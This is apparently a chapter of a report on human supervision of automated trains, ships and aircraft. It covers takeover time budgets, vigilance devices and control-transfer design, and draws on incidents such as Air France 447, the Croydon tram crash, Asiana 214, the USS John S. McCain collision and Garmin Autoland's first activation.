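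*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), a study for Europe's Rail, examines the move from Grade 1, where the driver drives, to Grade 2, where automatic train operation (ATO) drives and the driver supervises. For the Swedish part, a task analysis, researchers observed crews on manually driven passenger trains on the Iron Ore Line, listed their tasks, and used earlier research to infer how Grade 2 would change them. They expect drivers to experience fading attention, underload, complacency and skill loss, and to react more slowly to failures. The researchers say these predictions still need to be validated through expert workshops or field observations.

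The Dutch part did include measurements, taken in a simulation of the railway around Schiphol Airport with seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers. Traffic controllers set routes for trains, while network controllers reschedule or cancel them. The teams first worked through a delay and a disruption with today's trains, then repeated both with every train under Grade 2 ATO. After each session, participants rated their workload from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings.

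| Role | Delay, today's trains | Delay, ATO | Disruption, today's trains | Disruption, ATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The controllers' workload rose significantly in the delay scenario but not in the disruption. ATO follows the planned times, so network controllers had to revise the plan for late trains, which current Dutch procedures do not require. The traffic management software did not help them find or resolve conflicts between trains.

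Because the ATO sessions always came second, participants already knew the scenarios and found them easier, which should have lowered their ratings. But unfamiliar workstations and faults in the simulation may have raised the ratings. Technical interruptions also kept the researchers from analysing performance, so the study does not show whether busier controllers made more mistakes.

The drivers' ratings hardly changed, although only three of them rated the delay scenario with automatic train operation (ATO). In the debriefings, participants named boredom, reduced attention and skill loss as risks for drivers, but about an hour with ATO was too short to measure skill loss. The study measured extra work in the control room, but the drivers' loss of vigilance and skill remains an inference. These findings concern conventional ATO, but an AI co-pilot could also relieve the person on board and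 add to someone else's work.

### A missed error and a caught one

In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston. Soon after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had separated, and the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. These estimates did not correct for wind and current, but the autopilot kept using them as if they were GPS positions. When the ship grounded more than 30 hours later, it was about 17 miles off course.

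Officers on successive watches missed the small letters on the receiver's display that indicated the change. They plotted the ship's position regularly, but took it from the same receiver each time and did not check it against the separate radio navigation system on the bridge. On the last evening, the officer of the watch failed to see an expected buoy and carried on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named among the causes the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system, inadequate training and flaws in the system's design.

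In October 2017 a driver on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales reported that temporary speed restrictions were missing from his cab display. A signalling computer had failed to reload them after restarting the evening before, but the signalling staff could not see the error because their screen wrongly showed the restrictions as loaded. Four trains ran without the restrictions, though there was no accident. One train approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, according to the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch.

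The driver was driving the train himself, so he needed the speed limits. Bainbridge pointed out that people who control a process by hand notice odd values in the information they use to do it, though they may be just as poor at noticing others. This probably helped the driver, as did any memory of where the restrictions should have been. The signallers had only a screen that showed the same error, and the officers on the *Royal Majesty* likewise had only one source for the positions they plotted.

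Two incidents can't show how often supervisors succeed, especially since errors that people catch early seldom lead to an investigation. Both involved conventional systems.

### What the remedies achieve

Attention checks require the supervisor to do something at intervals, such as press a pedal or keep a log. They can show that the supervisor is awake, but not that the supervisor is checking the machine. Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Dressler and colleagues cite research in which keeping drivers aware and ready to respond over long periods remained a problem, even though some trains have vigilance pedals.

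Another idea is to insert artificial faults so that the supervisor has something to find. The complacency experiments give this some support, because people monitored better when the machine's reliability varied. But Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that was made to fail more often. Practising on faults in a simulator avoids that problem, although operators may behave differently when they know a fault is coming.

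The evidence for manual practice is more encouraging. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested a similar idea in a flight simulation. After people did an automated monitoring task by hand for ten minutes, they detected more of the automation's failures once it resumed. This may be compatible with the finding that simple practice fails to cure complacency, because doing the task by hand may remind people what to look for, whereas practice at supervising a reliable machine may teach them to monitor it less closely.

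In at least one experiment, pilots did better when a learned aid displayed its uncertainty. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes a test of a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and remove ice in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the others also saw its current confidence. Those who saw the confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to change their response when it wasn't working. The method depends on the confidence falling when the aid is likely to be wrong, and a neural network that is confident about an unfamiliar image would falsely reassure the crew.

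Explanations can make over-reliance worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on reading and reasoning tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their combined performance with the AI. The tasks did not involve transport, but a plausible explanation could mislead a ship's officer in the same way, particularly one with no time to check it.

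Designers can make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, for instance by having them decide before seeing the AI's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A ship's officer could choose a course before seeing the machine's proposal when another vessel is still several miles away, but a pilot with seconds to respond to a collision warning would not have time for this.

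## Handing control from machine to human

A person who notices a machine has gone wrong, or who gets an alert from it, still has to work out what is happening and change what the vehicle does. Whether they succeed depends on how long this takes and how much time is left.

### The steps and the time they need

A takeover that the machine starts has six steps:

1. The machine recognises that it has reached a limit, or soon will.
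2. It alerts the human.
3. The human reorients, which means leaving any other task and working out where the vehicle is, what it is doing and what is wrong.
4. The human decides what to do.
5. The human acts on the controls.
6. The vehicle responds, for instance by turning far enough to pass clear.

The takeover works only if these times add up to less than the time to harm:

t_recognise + t_alert + t_reorient + t_decide + t_act + t_respond < t_harm

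Here t_harm is the time from when the problem arises to the collision, or to the point where nobody can recover the vehicle. The time budget is the time a system allows for the human part, and the takeover time is the time the human actually uses.

The steps of a handover can overlap. A train driver can brake first and find the cause afterwards, because stopping is nearly always safe. A pilot has no single action that is right for every fault, so he or she has to understand more of the situation before acting.

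### A train at 160 km/h and two ships on a collision course

For a train it is easier to compare distances, because the time to impact grows as the train slows. At 160 km/h a train covers 44.4 metres a second. If it brakes at 0.7 m/s², its stopping distance is:

d = v² / (2 × a) = 44.4² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 1,410 m

Every 5 seconds the driver takes to take control adds about 220 metres to the distance the train needs to stop. If an alert comes when an obstacle is 1,700 metres ahead, the driver has about 6.5 seconds to start braking in time to avoid it. A driver who takes 10 seconds is only 3.5 seconds late, but the train still hits the obstacle at about 53 km/h. A braking train covers most of its stopping distance while it is still moving fast, and loses the last 50 km/h in the final 140 metres or so.

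An operator has more time to take over on a ship, but responding also takes longer. Two ships 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots will meet in 6 minutes. If an operator needs 3 minutes to grasp the situation and their ship needs 2 minutes to move clear of its old track, 1 minute is left to choose a turn and order it.

The time to harm can be short even when an aircraft in cruise is far from anything it could hit. A wrong movement of the controls can take it beyond its safe flying limits in less than a minute.

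### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night and in light turbulence. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. All the automation on board was conventional.

Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes whose pressure readings the computers use to calculate airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The pilot flying immediately announced that he had the controls. At about the same time, the flight control system switched from normal to alternate law, in which it no longer protects the aircraft against a stall. The aircraft also responded differently in roll to his sidestick.

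The aircraft began to roll to the right. The pilot corrected with large movements from side to side and also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute.

The crew received conflicting cues. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60 and became valid again after 29 seconds. The stall warning sounded briefly and stopped. Messages on the central screen listed functions that had stopped working, but none showed that the speed readings disagreed. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the crew fear they were flying too fast. The flight director, a pair of bars showing the pilot which way to steer, disappeared and came back, and at times it pointed nose-up. The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend, but the correction was too small.

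Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the disconnection. Within seconds the warning stopped, because the measured speeds had dropped so low that the computers rejected the readings that trigger it. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning returned. None of the three pilots said that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

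The pilot flying had his hand on the stick within seconds, but he never completed the reorientation. If takeover time were measured only to the first control input, this transfer would therefore have counted as a success. The transfer was also abrupt. In the same few seconds, the crew had to take over manual flight, adapt to a different control response and deal with missing speed data, with no explanation of the cause.

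French investigators attributed the first abrupt inputs partly to startle, the involuntary reaction to a sudden event, which here came during a quiet phase of flight. They found it harder to explain why the pilot kept pulling the nose up.

Other factors contributed heavily to the accident. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or the procedure for unreliable airspeed in cruise. The captain had left without clearly naming his deputy, and on an Airbus one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with the sidestick. Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) recalls the agency's own finding that Airbus had known of problems with that type of speed probe since at least 2002. Crews on earlier flights who lost their speed readings in cruise also failed to carry out the required emergency manoeuvre, but they kept control. An abrupt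 disconnection was therefore dangerous but not enough on its own to cause a crash.

A lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, but the Paris appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the appeal court held them "solely and entirely responsible", and that the presiding judge criticised the lower court for ignoring the causal chain in which the pilots acted. Both companies have said they will appeal. The verdict concerns criminal liability, so the pilots' inputs remain part of the sequence of events, but it rejects the idea that those inputs alone explain the crash.

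### How long people take

The most useful recent figures for ships come from *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 47 ship's masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. For the master, a ship under the officer's command resembles an autonomous one because it runs without the master's involvement until a call comes, and the master arrives without knowing what has happened.

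On average, the masters estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. The longest estimate was 10 minutes. For routine calls, the average was 6.1 minutes and the longest estimate was 30. Experience made practically no difference. For their most stressful call, the masters recalled needing 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 minutes available.

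These figures are based on memory and include the time taken to walk to the bridge. They apply better to a ship whose reduced crew rests until an alarm sounds than to a remote operator, who is already at a console but may face a delay in the data link.

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulator study in which 32 participants, some navigators and some video gamers, supervised one or three ships and had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. They did worse with the shorter window, with three ships, and without a decision support system. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. Half an hour of passive monitoring bored participants more than five minutes did, but had only minor effects on performance. This is mildly reassuring, though half an hour is only an eighth of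 a normal bridge watch.

Most measured takeover times come from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed them and found an average of 2.72 seconds, with individual studies averaging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they had been busy with another task, especially a mentally demanding one.

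Car experiments usually give the driver only seconds to take over. For example, *Your Interface, Your Control*, a 2025 simulator experiment with 37 participants, compared warnings of 4, 8 and 12 seconds. A driver can often see the problem through the windscreen, whereas a ship's officer may first have to work out several other vessels' courses from a radar display. The average takeover times for cars therefore do not apply to ships, but the wide variation between people and situations probably does.

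Comparable figures are scarcer for pilots and train drivers. Before the loss of Air France 447, aviation's safety model assumed that crews would react to a stall warning within a few seconds, but that flight's crew did not react as assumed in 54 seconds. *Train Driver Visual Performance* (Cogan and Milius) studied what 18 active train drivers saw in a simulator and how quickly they reacted to it. A driver who has been supervising ATO for an hour must also reorient, so reaction times from manual driving are better treated as a lower limit.

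### Why the slowest responses matter more than the mean

Two groups of train drivers can both take an average of 5 seconds to brake but have different collision rates. If drivers have 6.5 seconds to brake for an obstacle, a group whose members all take between 4 and 6 seconds will stop every train in time. In a group where nine drivers in ten take 3 seconds and the tenth takes 23, one train in ten will hit the obstacle, at about 115 km/h.

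A designer therefore needs to know what share of people exceed the time budget. The mean does not show this, and takeover times tend to have a long tail of slow responses. In a 2017 study, Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 car drivers in non-urgent takeovers, which took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to EE World Online. Some drivers may have taken longer because there was no urgency.

The masters' answers show the same problem. Nine of the 47 said they needed 5 minutes in an emergency, which in the example of the two ships would leave 1 minute for the decision and the turn. The slowest answer, 10 minutes, is longer than the average of 8.1 minutes that masters had in their most stressful call. A sample of 47 is also too small to tell us much about how long the slowest one in a hundred would need, and in a fleet with thousands of takeovers a year, such people will regularly have to take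 control.

Cogan and Milius use a survival model, which estimates the probability that a driver has still not reacted after a given number of seconds. If a similar model of takeovers showed that 2 per cent of drivers had not braked after 6.5 seconds, the designer could work out how much earlier the alert must come to reduce that failure rate.

### Designing the handover

An early warning gives the human more time. It works best where the limit is known in advance, such as the entrance to a port or a stretch of line where ATO is not allowed to drive. Elsewhere, the machine must predict when it will run into difficulty, and the further ahead it looks, the more often it will be wrong. If it alerts the officer to every vessel that might come close in 20 minutes, most of those alerts will prove unnecessary and the officer may learn to ignore them. Liang and colleagues also warn that too long a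 time budget can make drivers less alert.

Designers could instead adjust the warning time to the person. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) studies this idea for cars. In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, each driver took over nine times, with 7 seconds left before a collision, and then rated how much more or less time they would have liked. In a crew, the same approach would alert an officer earlier if they were busy with another task. But it depends on measuring the officer's state correctly, and an error could shorten the warning for an officer who needs more time.

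In a gradual transfer, the machine's share of control falls over several seconds instead of dropping to zero at once. This avoids a jolt when, for example, the autopilot has been holding the wings level against a steady force. But the same movement of the wheel has a different effect from one second to the next, just when the human is trying to learn how the vehicle responds. Combining their commands also fails when human and machine steer toward opposite sides of an obstacle. Handing over one task at a time avoids both problems. A pilot could take over the thrust while the autopilot keeps the wings level, and then take the rest.

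A machine that keeps the vehicle stable during the handover can help even when the human is slow to take over. For an aircraft that has lost its speed readings, this could mean holding a known pitch angle and thrust, neither of which depends on the pitot probes. The manual procedure for unreliable airspeed uses the same principle. On Air France 447 the autopilot disconnected instead, and the crew had to stabilise the aircraft and diagnose the fault at the same time. Keeping a vehicle stable does not always keep it safe, however, because a ship on a steady course may be heading towards another ship.

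A learned component could choose the manoeuvre that keeps the vehicle safe until a human takes over. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes vision-language models, neural networks trained on both images and text, that choose safety manoeuvres for an autonomous vessel. In a live trial, five people overrode a small research vessel. A trial of that size can reveal a confusing display, but it is too small to show how often operators would succeed. A vision-language model might also misread the same scene that had defeated the normal system.

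Requiring the machine to keep control until the human accepts it, for instance by pressing a button, prevents a period when neither is in control. But people can press a button before they understand what they are accepting, and a machine that has lost its sensors may be unable to wait. Designers therefore have to specify what happens if no confirmation comes. The fallback is fairly simple on trains. According to the Europe's Rail human-factors study, a Grade 2 driver must take over if automatic train operation (ATO) fails or the train enters a zone where ATO may not drive. If the driver does not take over, the train applies its emergency brakes. Ships and aircraft need a more elaborate fallback, which takes longer if it involves waking a resting pilot.

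Pilots have to prepare for startle before it happens. French investigators found that airline pilots trained on familiar, repetitive exercises, and they recommended adding surprise to the scenarios. A pilot can also learn one simple first action that is safe in many failures and leaves time to think, such as setting a known pitch and thrust. Simulators cannot fully reproduce real fear, so this training will probably reduce startle rather than remove it.

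The alert itself can make matters worse. On Air France 447, an alarm for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. A crew hearing that much noise may miss a more important alarm. Information from a person seems to work better. Wróbel and colleagues found that, of 37 masters who described their most stressful call, 27 rated the officer's handover as effective, while 18 rated the bridge alarms as effective. An officer can explain what is unusual about a situation, which a standard alarm cannot do. An AI co-pilot's alert could provide a similar explanation by stating what is wrong, what the system is doing now and how many minutes remain. That would help the crew reorient faster, provided the system has identified the problem correctly.

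### When the machine does not recognise its limit

All these designs rely on the machine to start the handover to the human. On Air France 447, the computers compared several speed measurements, and a programmed rule disconnected the autopilot when they disagreed. A learned component may have no such check. If a neural network mistakes a small wooden boat for waves, it can report clear water with high confidence, so it sends no alert and the ship sails on. Engineers can add a separate monitor to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it can also miss some.

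The human then also has to recognise the problem. In the example of the two ships, if the officer first notices the other vessel at 1 nautical mile, 4 of the 6 minutes have already passed. The display may also still show open water, so the officer has to decide whether to believe the screen or the view from the window. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) warns that operators of autonomous ships may misunderstand the automation's limits and miss the short period in which they can retake control.

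Veitch and colleagues tested both situations in a simulator. In the first event, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, participants had to detect the problem themselves. Everyone faced the events in that order, so practice may have improved their performance in the second and biased a direct comparison. Participants also knew they were in an experiment, where something was likely to happen. An officer on an ordinary night has much less reason to expect the automation to miss a boat.

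On a fast train, even a fully attentive driver may be unable to prevent a collision. If an obstacle detector misses a car on a level crossing and the driver sees it 600 metres ahead, a train travelling at 160 km/h will still hit the car at about 120 km/h, even if the driver brakes instantly. The driver cannot safeguard against that failure, however well the handover works. Engineers would have to make the detector reliable enough by itself, add an independent sensor such as one at the crossing, or have the train run more slowly.

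## Handing control from human to machine, and confusion over who has it

Control also passes from the human to the machine, as it does whenever a pilot switches on the autopilot. The handover is harder when a driver, officer or pilot falls asleep, becomes ill or loses consciousness, because that person cannot initiate it. The machine then has to infer from indirect signs that nobody is in control.

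### Detecting an absent or failing operator

The oldest device for stopping a train when its driver is incapacitated is the dead man's handle or pedal, which the driver must keep pressed. If the driver lets go, an alarm sounds and the brakes come on. This works if the driver falls away from the controls but may fail if the driver slumps onto them. A vigilance device therefore also requires a fresh action at intervals. On German trains, for example, the driver must briefly release a pedal at least every 30 seconds. On some trains, moving another control also resets the timer.

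Most merchant ships carry a bridge watch alarm. A 2002 IMO standard requires the officer to show every 3 to 12 minutes that he or she is present, usually by pressing a button. If the officer does not respond to a flashing light, an alarm sounds on the bridge after 15 seconds. After another 15 seconds it sounds where the master or a backup officer can hear it, and 90 seconds later it alerts more of the crew.

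The alarm summons another person but does not steer the ship. At the longest setting, the master may hear it 12.5 minutes after the officer last pressed the button. If the master then takes 2.9 minutes to get ready to act, the average in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, a ship at 15 knots will have travelled nearly 4 nautical miles since the button was pressed. That may be acceptable in mid-ocean, but in a channel the ship would run aground first. Crews can also switch the alarm off, and it was off when the cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground in Scotland in February 2015 with a drunk officer alone on the bridge.

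Some Boeing airliners measure the time since a pilot last used a switch or the radio, and display a prompt to respond if that time grows too long. A capable crew may touch nothing for a long time in a quiet cruise, so inactivity alone is weak evidence that the pilots are incapacitated.

Cameras give more direct evidence of alertness than timers and pedals do. An infrared lamp lights the operator's face, and software tracks the eyelids, gaze and head. The software usually relies on learned components to find the eyes in the image, whereas the timers and pedals are conventional. Such a system can detect drowsiness before the operator stops responding, but a driver can still stare at the track without paying attention to it.

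All these devices can make two errors. They can miss a real incapacity, or intervene when the operator is perfectly capable. A more sensitive device makes fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second. If p is the probability that the operator is incapacitated, intervening is worthwhile when:

p × harm of doing nothing > (1 − p) × harm of a needless intervention

If leaving an unconscious officer alone is 99 times as harmful as waking the master needlessly, the alarm should sound once the probability that the officer is incapacitated exceeds 1 per cent. If a needless takeover of the steering does a quarter as much harm as a missed incapacity, the machine should take over only once that probability exceeds 20 per cent. The machine can therefore use a light or a sound early to check on the officer, but it needs better evidence before it takes over.

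### A driver the safety device did not catch

Early on 9 November 2016, a tram left a tunnel near Sandilands junction in Croydon, south London, at about 78 km/h, approaching a curve with a limit of 20 km/h. It entered the curve at 73 km/h and overturned, killing seven of the 69 passengers. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness of the driving task, possibly in a microsleep. According to RAIB's *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017), he had needed to do very little for about 49 seconds.

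The tram had a dead man's handle, which the driver had to push down with a force of 5.5 to 8.5 newtons, roughly the weight of a bag of sugar. If he let go, an alarm would sound for four seconds and then the emergency brake would come on. The device worked correctly when investigators tested it. The driver had kept pressing the handle, and RAIB notes that the weight of an arm may be enough to hold it down. A stiffer handle would be harder to hold down by accident, but it could strain the hands of drivers who press it all day.

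A vigilance device might not have helped either. The tram's recorder shows that the driver moved the handle from drive to brake and back within about a second, about 185 metres before the curve. That movement would have reset any device that treats moving a control as a sign of alertness.

There was also little time to detect the problem. The tram would have overturned on the curve at any speed above 49 km/h. At 79 km/h, it covered 88 metres during a four-second alarm, and the emergency brake then needed up to 61 metres to slow it to 49 km/h. The alarm therefore had to start at least 149 metres before the curve. The driver normally began braking 340 metres before it, so a monitor would have had less than 9 seconds to detect the missed braking. The rails were wet that morning, which might have left even less time.

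A speed check like the ATP on main-line trains brakes whether the driver is asleep, ill or mistaken about where he is, so it would not have needed to monitor him. RAIB recommended that tramways develop such a system and consider devices that detect low alertness.

Other safety devices have missed the same kind of failure. At Waterfall in Australia in 2003, a train driver is believed to have had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs held the safety pedal down. In the Bronx in 2013, a driver reportedly fell asleep and his train overturned on a curve, although its device worked when investigators tested it. In Manchester in 2019, a tram passed a stop signal into the path of another tram, whose driver managed to stop. RAIB (2020) attributed this to the first driver's temporary loss of awareness, which the tram's safety device did not detect.

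The Croydon operator later installed an alertness monitor in its cabs, and Rail Engineer reports that the drivers' union called two days of strikes over it. The union objected to the monitor shining infrared light into drivers' faces. Even a monitor that works well technically can fail if drivers refuse to use it.

### Garmin Emergency Autoland, step by step

In 1999 a Learjet lost cabin pressure over the United States and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew before it crashed. All six people on board died, including the golfer Payne Stewart. According to The Air Current, this accident inspired Garmin, a manufacturer of aircraft electronics, to develop Emergency Autoland for small aircraft. Autoland is conventional automation, and it works as follows:

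1. A pilot or passenger presses a button. The system can also start by itself if the pilot has not interacted with the aircraft for some time, or after a loss of cabin pressure.
2. The autopilot and automatic thrust control hold the wings level and the speed steady, or climb if high ground is near.
3. The software chooses an airport. AVweb's *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* lists runway length, distance, terrain, weather and remaining fuel among the criteria.
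4. The system informs the passengers and broadcasts its intentions by radio. A touchscreen lets passengers talk to air traffic control.
5. It flies to the airport and lowers the flaps and landing gear.
6. It lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

The system cannot abandon an approach and try again, so if a vehicle strays onto the runway at the last moment, somebody else has to deal with it.

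The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified Garmin's Autoland in 2020. More than 2,500 aircraft are equipped with it, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026). *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one real emergency activation on record.

### The pilots who were not incapacitated

That activation was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. After a loss of pressure, the Garmin system begins an emergency descent and starts Autoland if the pilots do not intervene, according to AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. The pilots let the system continue, and the aircraft landed safely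 near Denver.

On the way, a synthetic voice repeatedly and falsely announced "pilot incapacitation" on the radio. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes the chief executive of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, on the reasons for the crew's decision. He said they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. He also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function".

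The crew could cancel Autoland and take back full control, or leave it on and accept its limits, including one on the radio. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew explaining that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, while the tower controller told another aircraft that the King Air had no radio. The confusion did no harm because the controller cleared the runway anyway, but he was preparing for an aircraft without a working crew.

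Garmin's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although the FAA accepts its use by partially incapacitated pilots. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes it as a tool for other emergencies too. The restriction matters because Garmin and the regulators based the safety case on a crew that could do nothing, which allowed Autoland to be less reliable than airliners' automatic landing systems. A Garmin executive declined to tell The Air Current which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

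Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland crashes once in 1,000 landings. If the only pilot is unconscious, it raises the chance of survival from almost zero to 99.9 per cent. But if a capable crew would crash only once in 10,000 such emergencies, leaving the system on makes a crash ten times as likely. The King Air's pilots were flying in masks, in ice, with an unexplained fault. Their own risk of crashing was therefore well above normal, and leaving Autoland on may have been safer, though one successful landing cannot prove that it was.

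The FAA opened an investigation, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began gathering information to decide whether to do the same. Neither appears to have published findings by mid-October 2026. Garmin has said it will learn from the event. One obvious change would be to let a conscious crew confirm they are present, correct the broadcast and use the radio while the system flies.

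### Taking over at the last moment

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which runs on conventional software, on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored terrain map and calculates the last point at which an automatic recovery would still clear the ground. If the aircraft reaches that point, the system takes control without assessing whether the pilot is capable of flying. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

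This works both for a pilot who has passed out in a hard turn and for one who has lost track of height while looking at a target. Footage the Air Force released in 2016 shows a student pilot losing consciousness in a turn. The F-16 dived until the system pulled it up, and the pilot came round in time to continue flying.

Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, so a collision-avoidance system that took over too early would interrupt ordinary flying, and pilots would switch it off. The designers therefore gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not impeding the pilot, and third to preventing collisions.

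A machine can act later than a human, which reduces nuisance activations. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres a second, losing 125 metres of height every second. The pull-up takes about 210 metres. If rolling upright first takes one second, the recovery needs about 335 metres plus a margin. For a pilot with a reaction time of 2 seconds, a warning would have to sound at 585 metres plus the margin. At that height, a pilot in full control may not yet have started a planned pull-up, so the warning could be a nuisance.

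The pilot can override the recovery. This protects against an error in the map or the position, but it also lets a disoriented pilot override a correct recovery.

By mid-2019, the official count was seven F-16s and eight lives saved, and it has grown since. Each case depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is fairly reliable here because the system acts only when hardly any time is left.

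Auto GCAS has an easier problem than an AI co-pilot on a ship would. Mountains do not move, recovery takes seconds, and pulling up is nearly always right. A ship needs minutes to turn clear of another vessel, and if it waits until the last possible moment, the other vessel may already have started its own turn. If a learned component detects the obstacle, the software must also allow for false detections.

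### Asiana 214

Even a capable operator can be wrong about what the machine is doing. On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to its runway was out of service, and the plane was too high. The captain flying it, who was experienced but still training on the 777, selected a mode called flight level change to descend.

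The crew had already set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the autopilot began to climb and the thrust increased. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The automatic thrust control then switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and does not control speed. The function that normally adds thrust when a 777 gets too slow does not work in this mode.

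The pilot still expected the system to maintain the speed. The display showed HOLD, but apparently none of the three pilots in the cockpit realised what that meant for their speed. The target was 137 knots, and the aircraft slowed to about 103. The crew recognised the problem about 11 seconds before impact but did not begin to abandon the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet, too low and slow to climb away. It struck a seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

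In its 2014 report, the NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's mishandling of the descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of the speed and the late decision to go around. It also criticised the complexity of the automation and how Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described it. Mode confusion explains why the pilot did not add thrust, but not why nobody acted on the falling speed, which was on the displays throughout. As on Air France 447, the crew had the information they needed but did not put it together in time.

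### USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer *John S. McCain* was approaching the busy Singapore Strait before dawn. The helmsman was controlling both steering and thrust. The captain saw him struggling to keep course and ordered a second sailor, at the neighbouring station, to take over the thrust. The crew made the change on touchscreens and unknowingly transferred the steering to the second station as well. The helmsman found that his wheel no longer worked and reported a loss of steering.

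The steering still worked, but the second sailor had control of it without knowing. The rudder had moved to amidships during the transfer. The helmsman had been holding a little starboard rudder to stay on course, so the ship began to swing to port.

The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The controls for the two propellers were no longer linked, so the second sailor slowed only the port one. For more than a minute, the starboard propeller turned the ship further to port. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the destroyer collided with the tanker *Alnic MC*, and ten sailors died.

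The NTSB mainly blamed poor oversight by the US Navy, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the steering was in a backup mode that let one station take control without the other's consent. The Navy later decided to replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, which sailors can see and feel.

Software transferred the steering between humans, with no autopilot involved. Software could also transfer it between an officer and an AI co-pilot just as quietly, though this is an inference from a conventional system.

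### Rules for a clear transfer

These cases suggest four requirements.

Each control should have one holder, and displays should show who or what it is. A single "automatic" or "manual" light is not enough, because different people or systems can control steering and thrust. On the *McCain*, every station should have shown who controlled the steering and each propeller's thrust, and whether the two propellers were linked. An airliner's display should likewise show whether the pilot or the machine is controlling speed.

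Pilots hand over an aircraft by positive acknowledgement, in which one says "you have control" and the other answers "I have control". Software can enforce the same rule when control passes from human to machine or back. An unconscious pilot can neither offer nor accept control, so emergency systems need an exception that lets them take over after a countdown unless someone vetoes it. Silence doesn't prove that the crew is incapacitated, as the King Air case showed, so the emergency broadcast should say only that the crew has not responded.

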